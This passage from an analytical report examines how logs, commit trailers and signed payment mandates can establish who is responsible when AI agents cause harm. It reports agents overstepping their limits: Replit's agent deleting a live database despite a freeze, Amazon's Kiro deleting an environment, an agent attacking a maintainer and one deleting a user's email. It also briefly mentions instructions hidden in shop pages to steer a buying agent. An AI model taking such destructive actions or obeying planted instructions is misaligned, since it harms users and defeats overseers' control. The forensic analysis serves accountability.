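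The code freeze existed only as a request in the chat, so it is hard to check whether the agent broke an instruction. SaaStr reports that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the system could not have logged an override. SaaStr also says the agent was warned eleven times in capital letters during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings alongside its mention of the fictional people, which suggests the warnings were about something other than the freeze. The full chat would show which account is right.

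Recovering the data could also have damaged that record. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards all later changes, including database changes and the "AI conversation context". It is not publicly known whether Lemkin's rollback removed any of the chat, but his screenshots preserved parts of it. Exporting the conversation and the database logs before restoring anything would preserve this evidence.

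Replit's design had also put development work and live data in one database, so a command meant for testing could destroy customer records. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the two shared a database. Replit soon began to separate development and live databases automatically and gave the agent access to its internal documentation. These changes are consistent with the shared database and the agent's lack of documentation being causes, but they don't explain why the agent issued the command.

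### User error or agent error at Amazon

In the dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, by contrast, the company had investigated and written an internal report. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the claim that engineers had let the agent make changes and that it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

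Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

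| Point | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Kiro chose to delete and re-create an environment | A misconfigured role, meaning a set of access permissions |
| Human part | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | 13 hours | Brief, one service in one region |
| Second event | An earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

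These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. In its post, Amazon neither denies that Kiro deleted the environment nor describes what the agent did. In an earlier statement, reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. The Decoder also reports that Amazon first said the second event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". This could fit the later denial if the event happened elsewhere in the company, but Amazon's post doesn't explain the change in wording.

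Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, according to a copy of the report quoted on Hacker News. This control is separate from the engineer's permissions. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't show why Kiro chose it, whether it asked first, or whether anybody agreed. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson saying that users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the engineer could have given consent in advance.

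A complete log would answer these questions, and some answers would nearly settle the dispute:

| What the log might show | Whose error it would suggest | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro asked to delete the environment and the engineer agreed | The engineer's | Whether the request made the consequences clear |
| The engineer had forbidden deletion and Kiro did it anyway | The agent's | Why the role allowed it |
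| The engineer had switched off confirmation and Kiro chose deletion | Either, depending on what each should have done | Nearly everything the two sides now dispute |

The phrase "without intervention" fits the last row best. If that is what happened, Amazon and its critics could read the same log and keep their positions. Amazon would point to the engineer who removed a safeguard and to the role's overly broad permissions. Its critics would reply that a competent engineer with the same access would have repaired the service without deleting its environment. Each of these conditions would probably pass the but-for test, so the test would not settle the disagreement either.

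No single log contains the evidence needed to support Amazon's comparison with other tools. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but notes that an agent made this one. To find out whether using an agent made the error more likely, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents choose a destructive repair when they have the same access and the same fault to fix. The company told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That lack of evidence is informative only if Amazon's incident reports consistently record when an agent was involved.

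Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own description. Amazon sells Kiro, and blaming "user error" protects the product. Some Amazon employees were sceptical of the AI tools the company wanted them to use. The labels "user" and "agent" also leave out a third possible cause, the organisation that set up the work. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as in one engineer's settings.

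Whether the incident is labelled human error or agent error matters little to an affected customer, because Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the service. It matters more to the engineer, who may take the blame, and to other companies deciding how much freedom to give Kiro.

### Missing, withheld and inconclusive records

Sometimes nobody made or kept the necessary record. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, SOUL.md had no edit history to show when its combative lines appeared, although ordinary version control would have kept one. Companies make the same mistake. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes clients who look for logs for three days, then report that they never stored them, though they thought they had. She is talking about employees' unapproved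 use of AI tools, and her firm sells help with such incidents, but the problem applies equally to agents that nobody expected to have to investigate.

People can also destroy a record when they rush to stop the harm. AI Investigations advises responders to revoke an agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it. It recommends killing the agent only as a last resort, because that can erase evidence held in memory. Revoking the agent's access to Yue's mailbox would have stopped the deletions and kept the session intact. But this is hard to do while watching one's email disappear, and it helps only if the user has prepared for it.

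In other cases, the record exists but its holder does not release it. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon never published its internal report on the December outage. Replit presumably had database logs and a record of the agent's session when Masad confirmed the deletion. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such records, which may expose customer data or weaknesses in their systems, and a private person like Yue has even better reasons not to publish a log full of her email. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a record was withheld or never existed. MJ Rathbun's operator may have a full session log or none, and in either case Shambaugh has only the activity on GitHub.

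A complete, public record may not settle who is responsible. Even if the operator's log were published and contained no order to attack Shambaugh, people would still disagree about how much to blame someone who gave an agent a combative personality, told it to respond without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack. More logging would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about how closely an operator ought to supervise an agent. Lemkin and Replit had less to dispute, even without a published log, because Masad had called the deletion "unacceptable" and accepted that his company's product should never have made it possible.

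## Commit tags and the tracing of vulnerable code

In the incidents above, the people who held the logs mostly kept them private. Open-source projects publish their code history, so anyone who learns of a vulnerability in one can look up the commit that introduced it and check it for the name of an AI tool. A group at Georgia Tech has run this check on tens of thousands of security advisories, which are public notices of known vulnerabilities. Its results depend on which tools add their names to commits and how often developers leave those names in place.

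### What Git records about a change

Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, stores two identities with every commit. The author wrote the change, and the committer added it to the repository. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor emailed. Git copies the names and email addresses from the settings on the user's machine and does not verify them. An agent that works on a developer's machine will normally commit under the developer's name unless its software adds its own mark.

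Such a mark usually goes in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by:" followed by a name and an email address. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of programmers who use Claude Code, explains that a commit can list any number of extra authors this way and that GitHub displays them. A trailer is ordinary text, so a person or program can add, change or delete it before publishing the commit. Changing it afterwards also changes the commit's identifier, which anyone with a copy of the earlier history could notice.

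To find where a line of code came from, developers run `git blame`, which lists the last commit that changed each line of a file. That commit may not be the one that introduced a fault in the line. If Erik writes a faulty line and an agent later re-indents it, `git blame` will by default list the agent's commit.

### How coding tools mark their commits

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found four main kinds of trace left by AI tools. Devin, OpenHands and some other agents commit from their own accounts. Replit and Claude Code add fixed text to the commit message, and Claude Code's text includes a co-author trailer with an Anthropic email address. Aider, a terminal coding tool, adds "(aider)" to the developer's author name. Other tools leave only a configuration file in the repository, which shows that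 somebody set the tool up but not what it wrote. In the December 2024 data, the code editor Cursor had configuration files in 28,909 projects but no detectable commits.

A search for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus searched their data for autumn 2025 and found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in the author field. When they also searched the commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so a search of the author field alone would have found 3.3% of them. The larger figure is still a minimum, because nobody knows how many of Claude Code's commits have no trace at all.

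Products with the same brand name can also leave very different traces. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent commits from its own account, and the same data contain more than 1.1 million of its commits. Copilot's in-editor suggestions, which developers accept a few words or lines at a time, left almost no trace.

### From an advisory to an AI tool

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to find published vulnerabilities that AI-written code had introduced. Its name comes from "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting a model, often without reading the result. The tracker works in five steps:

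1. It loads advisories from public databases, including GitHub's own and the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It follows links in the advisories and, if they lead nowhere, searches GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's identifier.
3. It compares the code before and after the fix, then runs `git blame` on the old version to find the commits that introduced the lines the fix changed. It does this only for files that a language model considers relevant to security.
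4. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers, bot email addresses and set phrases in messages. It ignores ordinary automation, such as programs that update a project's dependencies.
5. A language model reads the fix to work out the vulnerability's type and root cause. It then examines each tagged commit and judges whether that commit introduced the flaw. The tracker drops the case if the model finds every tagged commit unrelated to the flaw or unlikely to have caused it.

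Suppose a web application lets visitors download any file on its server because one line joins a folder name to whatever file name the visitor types. The fix rewrites that line. `git blame` traces the old line to a commit from three months earlier with a Claude Code trailer. The model must then determine whether that commit wrote the unsafe line or only moved it from another file. Without this check, the tracker would also count commits that only moved unsafe code.

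Software researchers call the tracing in step 3 SZZ, after the initials of its inventors. It works best when a fix replaces a faulty line. When a fix adds something that was missing, such as a login check, no old line contains the mistake, so the software can only examine the lines around the gap. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, gives missing authentication as his example of a design flaw in agent-written code, so this weakness in SZZ may affect some of the most serious cases.

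Georgia Tech SSLab's method page warns that `git blame` can pick the wrong commit and that the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, may misjudge borderline cases, but it gives no error rate. The project's public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, lists GPT-5.4 High as the verifier of its most recent cases, so the lab has apparently changed models, and it is unclear which model checked the older ones. A proper validation would have people re-examine a sample of the cases the model accepted and a sample of those it rejected.

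Khosravani and Mockus tested a related method, which attributes a bug to the last commit to the same file instead of the same line. On 357 file pairs from human bug fixes, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI tool or a person had made the earlier change. This is weak evidence for the file method, because AI commits were so rare in the sample that two methods that always answered "human" would have agreed completely. The file method traced 2.0% of pairs to an AI commit and the line method 1.1%, or about seven pairs against four. Agreement between two approximations also does not show that either found the true origin of a bug.

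### Seventy-four cases, then seventy-eight

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, published on 13 April 2026, reported 74 confirmed cases from more than 43,000 advisories. Fourteen were critical and 25 were high-severity. About 18 dated from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

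The increase in March is steeper than those figures show, because the count of 74 was taken before the month ended. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-generated code, dates it to 20 March. But the Radar counts cases by disclosure date, so the rise doesn't show that AI tools began to write worse code in March. More AI code or a burst of advisories from one popular project would produce the same pattern. OpenClaw, the personal agent program that MJ Rathbun's operator and Summer Yue used, accounts for five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard and, according to Zhao, around 20 of all confirmed cases.

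The latest count is 78, of which 43 are critical or high, and it covers up to 24 March 2026. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama written after 13 July, gave the same total and coverage date, so the public count seems not to have changed for months.

By the time of that count, the Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories but found a fix for only 24% of them. Its results therefore come from about 11,200 advisories, and the 78 cases are roughly 0.7% of those. The tracker cannot determine who wrote the vulnerable code for the other 35,600 or so. If AI tools introduced the same share of those vulnerabilities, the total across all the scanned advisories would be about 325. That assumption may well be wrong, since some of the untraceable advisories concern closed-source products, whose developers may use AI differently.

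Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number across open-source software is probably five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but whose developers have removed most of the tools' traces. If AI tools had written every flaw in OpenClaw, the project's true count would be about 15 times the confirmed one. But OpenClaw is an extreme case, and Zhao does not explain how he extrapolated from such projects to all open-source software. His estimate is an informed guess by someone who has read many of these cases. The 74 cases are a firmer figure, but only as a minimum, and only to the extent that the model's verdicts are right.

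### When the tool with more tags looks worse

A tracker that relies on tags will find more flaws from tools that tag more of their commits. Suppose tool A introduces 100 flaws and tags 90% of its commits, while tool B introduces 300 flaws and tags 5%. If flawed commits are tagged at the same rate as other commits, the tracker finds 90 flaws from A and 15 from B. Tool A then appears to have introduced six times as many flaws as B, when it actually introduced a third as many.

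Dividing each count by the tool's tagging rate would recover the true numbers, but nobody knows the rates, and when a rate is low, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. Assuming that B tagged 3% of its commits would give an estimate of 500 flaws, while assuming 10% would give 150.

Anyone who can count tagged commits as well as tagged flaws can make a better comparison. Suppose A made 50,000 commits in all and B made 75,000.

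| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws introduced | 100 | 300 |
| Flaws found by the tracker | 90 | 15 |
| Tagged commits | 45,000 | 3,750 |
| Flaws found per 1,000 tagged commits | 2 | 4 |
| True flaws per 1,000 commits | 2 | 4 |

The tagging rate cancels out, so the comparison correctly shows that B is the riskier tool. This works only if tagged and untagged commits are equally likely to contain flaws. If careless developers were more likely to remove the tags, their tool would look safer than it is.

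The Radar has attributed far more cases to Claude Code than to any other tool. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* attributes 27 of the 35 cases in March to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin and one each to Aether and Cursor. Zhao thinks the lead is mostly due to tagging, because Claude Code "always leaves a signature" while Copilot's suggestions in the editor leave none. The Register points instead to Claude Code's rapid rise in popularity.

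*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking how much of Claude Code's lead these explanations could account for. It covers commits from 1,226 established projects, including about 169,800 made between June 2025 and August 2026 that bear the marks of one of five agents. Claude Code accounts for 83% of these marked commits and Copilot for 16%, compared with 77% and 11% of the Radar's March cases. Claude Code's lead is therefore about as large as one would expect if its tagged commits were no more likely to contain a vulnerability than Copilot's. The comparison is rough, because the two sources cover different projects and periods, and the Radar has only four Copilot cases for March.

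The choice of projects also matters. The established projects are a fairer comparison than Khosravani and Mockus's much wider collection, where many commits by tools such as Replit are probably in small personal projects, for which nobody writes security advisories. Claude Code made only half of the tagged commits in that collection from December 2025 to April 2026, in a list of tools that leaves out Copilot, so by that measure it would look over-represented among the vulnerabilities.

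Panorama points out that the Radar also cannot show whether AI tools produce more vulnerabilities than people do, because it does not count the flaws that people introduced. Khosravani and Mockus found that when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from Claude Code a third as often as its share of commits would predict. They call this their weakest evidence about code quality because 15% to 46% of the later commits were missing from their data.

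### Missing and deleted tags

Claude Code adds its trailer only by default, so Zhao's "always" is too strong. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code users can replace the attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. A user can therefore remove a tool's name, or substitute another's, without leaving any sign of the change in the commit. OpenClaw shows that developers do remove tags on a large scale.

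Tags also get lost by accident. On GitHub, developers often propose changes through a pull request, a page where others can review several commits before merging them. Many projects then squash these commits into one, which may lack the tags that the originals had. Khosravani and Mockus think this explains why they found only 843 commits with the signature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when another data set lists 814,522 pull requests by Codex. The Radar may recover some of the tags that squashing removed. One of its recent cases has "PR" beside the tool's name, which suggests that the evidence came from the pull request.

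Code that a person copies from a chat window never had a tag. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 181,555 student commits from three years of a prototyping course. None had a co-author trailer from an AI tool, although some students wrote in their project descriptions that ChatGPT or another tool had produced part of the code. A tracker that reads only commit metadata would have classified all of these commits as human work.

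Professional projects often have few disclosures too. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched commits and pull requests for any mention of AI help. The median share of 2026 pull requests with such a mention was 0.43% across eleven quantum-computing projects and 4.56% across eight other scientific projects. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do, which may partly explain the difference. One person's habits can also dominate the figures. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 disclosed AI help, and one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

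SSLab hopes to recognise AI-written code by its style when tags are missing. Results from Horikawa and colleagues suggest that this will be difficult. They removed the agents' marks from the commits and trained programs to tell agent commits from human ones in projects the programs had not seen. Given one commit of each kind, the best program gave the agent's commit the higher score up to 86% of the time. But only about 6% of the commits came from agents, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false alarms than correct flags. At best, 33% of the commits a program flagged came from agents.

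Most of the useful signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the typical human one. A developer who wanted to hide an agent's work could shorten the message. One common method did barely better than chance at recognising Claude Code when its training data included none of Claude Code's commits.

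The true precision may be somewhat higher than 33%, because some commits labeled "human" probably came from agents whose tags someone had removed. Even so, it would be far too low for attributing a vulnerability to an AI tool. Horikawa and colleagues recommend such scores only for choosing which commits to review first.

A person reviewing a commit may also have no firm evidence of whether AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor replied that he had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show whether this was true.

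### Tags that credit a tool with too much

Errors in the other direction became more likely in April 2026, when Microsoft changed a default in VS Code, its widely used code editor. A setting introduced in March could add Copilot as co-author of a commit, but it was off by default. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, a product manager proposed changing the default to "all", and a colleague merged the change on 16 April without a release note. Heise online's *WTF* reports that the tag then appeared whenever a Copilot feature had contributed to a change, including inline completions. A developer who accepted one suggested line in a 500-line commit would get the same tag as one who let an agent write everything.

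Horikawa and colleagues report that the default changed in three consecutive releases, so a Copilot trailer from the first half of 2026 can mean different things depending on the editor version. The Radar's published count stops on 24 March, so this change did not affect it. In later data, the number of vulnerabilities linked to Copilot could rise sharply even if nobody wrote code differently.

Detection rules also misidentify some commits. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of their results by hand. The commits found through bot accounts were all correctly identified, but of those found through message text, only 75% were correct in the autumn 2025 data and 90.5% in the spring 2026 data. Some human authors are named Claude, so a search by name can mistake their commits for the agent's.

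Among the correct matches in commit messages, Khosravani and Mockus judged that 4.8% were human work with an agent as co-author and the rest mainly the agent's. They had the message and the project's address but no record of who typed what, so this figure is weak evidence of how much of each commit a person had written or changed. Squashing can also extend a tag to human work. If an agent's commit is combined with three human commits and the trailer survives, it covers all four.

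People also rewrite agent code after it enters the project. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code were changed further, for example to fix bugs or follow the project's conventions. If a person introduces a flaw while revising an agent's line, `git blame` should show the person's commit. If the person revises the line before it is committed, the record contains only the final text and the agent's trailer.

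### What projects ask contributors to disclose

Projects have begun to write their own rules for disclosing AI help. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a survey of contribution guidelines, found that they commonly recommend naming the tool, describing how much it helped, and adding a trailer such as Co-Authored-By or Assisted-By. A project called picoclaw requires contributors to choose one of three levels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The lowest level also covers code written without AI, so every contributor has to make a statement. A missing trailer, by contrast, could mean that there was no AI help or that the contributor forgot or chose not to mention it.

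The Linux kernel records AI help and human responsibility in separate commit trailers. Contributors add a Signed-off-by trailer to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must never add this trailer. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add the trailer and take full responsibility for the contribution. An Assisted-by trailer records the AI help. The rule took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

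At first, the Assisted-by trailer had to name the agent and the model version. On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing both with the word "LLM". He complained that the kernel's history was becoming free advertising for AI companies and that nobody had explained what the details were for. He also thought that most people outside the core group of contributors did not disclose their AI use. Reviewers would still know from the shorter tag to take particular care. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the patch. The rules now require only "Assisted-by: LLM", and naming other analysis tools is optional.

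Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the requirement because not everyone followed it and the resulting data were "flawed at best". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that they should then get people to follow it, in an exchange that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) showed that an agent could easily add notes on how a developer had used it, such as "design, codegen, tests". Replying to Brauner, another contributor jokingly suggested the label "everything and I have no clue what any in here does" for the worst case.

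Ryabitsev's notes would be more useful than the bare tag for tracing a vulnerability, because if a patch's author used AI only for tests, a flaw in the patch probably came from a person. Dropping the model's name has a drawback that Brauner did not consider. Zhao argues that developers who use the same model get the same bugs in different projects, so a pattern found in one project can help find bugs in many others. Claude Code's trailer has included the model's name, which would let a maintainer who found such a bug look up other commits from that model. Under the new kernel rule, a maintainer could list the patches made with AI help but couldn't narrow the list to one model. Brauner is right, however, that such a list would be incomplete under either rule.

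Agent Trace, an open format that Cursor proposed in early 2026, records AI contributions by line instead of by commit. It lists the ranges of lines that a model wrote and can link each range to the conversation that produced it. If an agent wrote the tests in a commit and a developer wrote the unsafe function, a line-level record would distinguish the two, whereas a commit trailer would cover both. Line-level records are harder to maintain, because later edits move lines and someone has to decide how to attribute a line that a person partly rewrote. The coding tool also has to create the records, so code pasted from a chat window would still have no recorded origin.

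### From a tagged commit to a cause

A genuine tag shows that a tool had some part in a commit. If the Radar's tracing and its model's verdict are also correct, that commit introduced the vulnerability. This evidence does not show who wrote the faulty lines or why.

Suppose Dana asks an agent for a page where customers can upload files. The agent includes a check that rejects dangerous file types. The check also rejects a file Dana needs for a demonstration, so she deletes the check and commits the result with the agent's trailer. Months later, someone exploits the missing check. `git blame` would lead to a tagged commit that did introduce the vulnerability, and the Radar would probably attribute it to the agent. If Dana had instead told the agent to leave out all checks, the public history would look the same.

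The session log would distinguish these versions, but Claude Code may have deleted it long before anyone discovers the vulnerability. The links that GitHub's cloud agent puts in its commit messages would help if GitHub still had the logs.

Better tests of the code can strengthen part of the chain. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) took tagged commits from more than 6,000 repositories and ran static analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of error, on the versions immediately before and after each commit. An error that appears only in the later version must have come in with that commit, so there is no need to trace backwards from a fix. But this method finds only errors that the tools can detect. It also relies on the same tags, so it would still attribute Dana's deletion to the agent.

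Under the but-for test, the commit in Dana's case plainly caused the vulnerability, but finding out whether using an AI tool made such a mistake more likely requires a comparison, as with Amazon's outage. Panorama describes a study in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. The tool improved some aspects of how their code worked, but did not significantly improve how safely they used programming interfaces, and many did not notice that their solutions were still insecure. Such a study can show whether a tool changes the average risk, but not whether the mistake in Dana's commit would have happened without it.

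Commit metadata is often better at identifying the person who has to answer for a change. Dana's name is in the author field, and in the Linux kernel a Signed-off-by trailer would also show that she had accepted responsibility for the code, whoever wrote it. Sometimes the link to a person is missing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* had to discard 1.6 million commits with Claude's trailer because GitHub listed no user account for the author. Most came from bots or squashed pull requests. For those commits, an investigator would know which tool took part but would have to look elsewhere for the person who used it.

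## Payment records that name an agent

A card payment can be traced to a person but not to the tool, the reverse of those commits. If Farah lets an agent type her card number into a shop's checkout page, her bank receives the same details as if she had typed the number herself. Payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google introduced in 2025. The browser name or network address in the shop's web logs may suggest automation, but Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that software can fake both.

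A blockchain record contains the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, and anyone can read it. The signature on a transfer proves that whoever signed it had the private key, the secret number that controls the sending address. The signature is equally valid whether a person, an agent or a thief used the key.

Payment companies and blockchain developers have designed several schemes that add evidence about the agent and its permission. The schemes differ mainly in who signs what.

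### Google's signed mandates

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart of goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for that cart.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the cart. The user then reviews it on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model, and approves both mandates. Each mandate contains the same hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's signed cart, so nobody can attach the approval to a different cart without being detected.

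If the user will be away, they first approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a maximum price, and contain the agent's public key, which others can use to check its signatures. The agent later fills a cart and signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its private key. The merchant and the provider of the payment credential must check that the purchase stays within the user's limits. The merchant and its payment processor then return receipts. Older descriptions, including PayPal's, call the two kinds of approval a Cart Mandate and an Intent Mandate.

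A third party with the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes, check the signatures and establish which key was used to approve which cart, at what price and under what limits. The Payment Mandate can also show a bank or card network that an agent was involved, as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) explains. But AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these documents, how an arbitrator would obtain them or how to resolve a dispute.

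The record of a user's approval is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the user may not have signed it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature can come from either a credential belonging to the user or a key held by a trusted agent provider. In the second case, the company that supplies the agent vouches for the approval. If Farah then denied approving anything, the main evidence against her would come from a company whose software might be at fault.

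### The card networks' schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, puts a signature in each web request that an agent sends to a merchant. The agent must first register, and its public key goes into a directory that Visa hosts. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature is valid only for one merchant's site and the exact page the agent is using. It also includes timestamps and a number that works only once, and a tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

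The merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its web traffic, can then verify that the request came from whoever holds a registered agent's key. Visa claims that the merchant can also verify that the agent has the user's permission, but this depends on what the request contains. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent signs the consumer and payment details with the same key as the request. Those signatures prove that the agent claimed to act for a particular cardholder. To prove that the cardholder agreed, the details must also include something that the cardholder or the bank separately signed.

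All seven checks that Lohe and Allen describe take place when the request arrives. Months later, an investigator could repeat the signature check only if the agent's public key was still available and someone had stored the request.

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same signature method to recognise registered agents. The agent then pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that Mastercard has formatted to fit a shop's existing card fields. Merchants don't have to rebuild their checkout pages, but the card form alone may look the same as it would for a human purchase. In that case, the evidence that an agent paid would come from the signed request or from Mastercard's record of the token.

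In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a separate record of the user's permission. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, divides the record into three layers when the agent shops alone:

| Layer | Signed with the key of | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
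| 2 | The user's device | The limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final cart for the merchant and the final payment details for the card network | About five minutes |

If the user confirms the final purchase, the agent only forwards the approval and there is no third layer.

Each layer contains the key that must sign the next, so a verifier can trace a purchase back through the user's device to a card account. This is better evidence of permission than the agent's own claim to be acting for a cardholder. But it shows only that Farah's device approved the limits, and someone else who could unlock her phone might have approved them.

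### Agent registries on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, first published in August 2025. In the current design, whoever registers an agent sends a signed transaction from a wallet and receives a numbered token representing the agent. The token can link to a public file with the agent's name, description and contact points. The owner can also attach a payment wallet, but must prove control of a new wallet with a signature from it.

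Anyone can verify which address owns the token, which wallet is attached to it and when either changed. The standard does not cover payments. According to the specification published by Ethereum, registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

Most registrations would give an investigator few leads. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues examined more than 170,000 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one working contact point. On Ethereum, 1% of owner wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents, partly because platforms registered agents for others. An owner's address may therefore lead to a platform rather than to whoever runs the agent.

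*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, its model or software version and its authority to use a wallet. The ERC-8004 file has no dedicated field for the operator's legal name or the model. Singh (2026) warns in *What is ERC-8004?* that owners can also sell an agent's token, and that the agent's reputation goes to the buyer. If an agent caused a loss on 3 May and its owner sold it on 10 May, an investigator who looked up the current owner on 20 May would find the wrong party. The blockchain keeps the earlier ownership record, so the investigator can check who owned the agent on 3 May.

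Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent's payment address starts out as its owner's address. Until the owner changes the agent's address, payments by the person and the agent can appear under the same one.

### The wrong boots for $180

Suppose Farah asks an agent to buy waterproof hiking boots from a particular shop for up to $200. She approves open mandates that name the shop and the limit, and lets the agent choose the boots. It buys canvas boots for $180, and Farah complains when they arrive.

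Every signature is valid. The agent's key matches the one in Farah's mandates, the shop is the one she named, and the price is $20 below her limit. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the cart that the shop signed.

| Question | What the signed record establishes |
|---|---|
| Could this agent spend Farah's money? | Yes, up to $200 at this shop |
| What did it order? | Canvas boots for $180 |
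| Did the shop accept the order? | Yes, it signed the cart and returned a receipt |
| Did Farah ask for waterproof boots? | Only if her mandate includes that requirement |
| Why did the agent choose canvas boots? | Nothing |

The record would have been more useful if the agent had spent $220. The shop and the credential provider should both have refused that purchase, so accepting it would have been evidence that they had failed to apply the limit. At $180, none of the required checks failed.

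Even if the mandate included the word "waterproof", software might not have stopped the purchase. Under Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount, payee and merchant, but product names, brands, colours and sizes only provide context. A mandate can also list permitted items, but this helps less when the user wants the agent to find the product. If the word was missing, Farah's approval could count against her, although the agent may have left it out, since under AP2 the shopping agent drafts the mandates that the user approves.

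The agent may have chosen the boots because it misread the product page, which would point to the company that supplied the agent. The page may have wrongly described the boots as waterproof, which would point to the shop. Or a seller or an outsider may have hidden instructions in the page, which would point to whoever planted them. Aviv and colleagues explain that AP2's signatures do not protect the catalogue data, tool results and messages that shape a purchase before anyone signs it, and conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) likewise warns that a valid message can rest on false or outdated product information.

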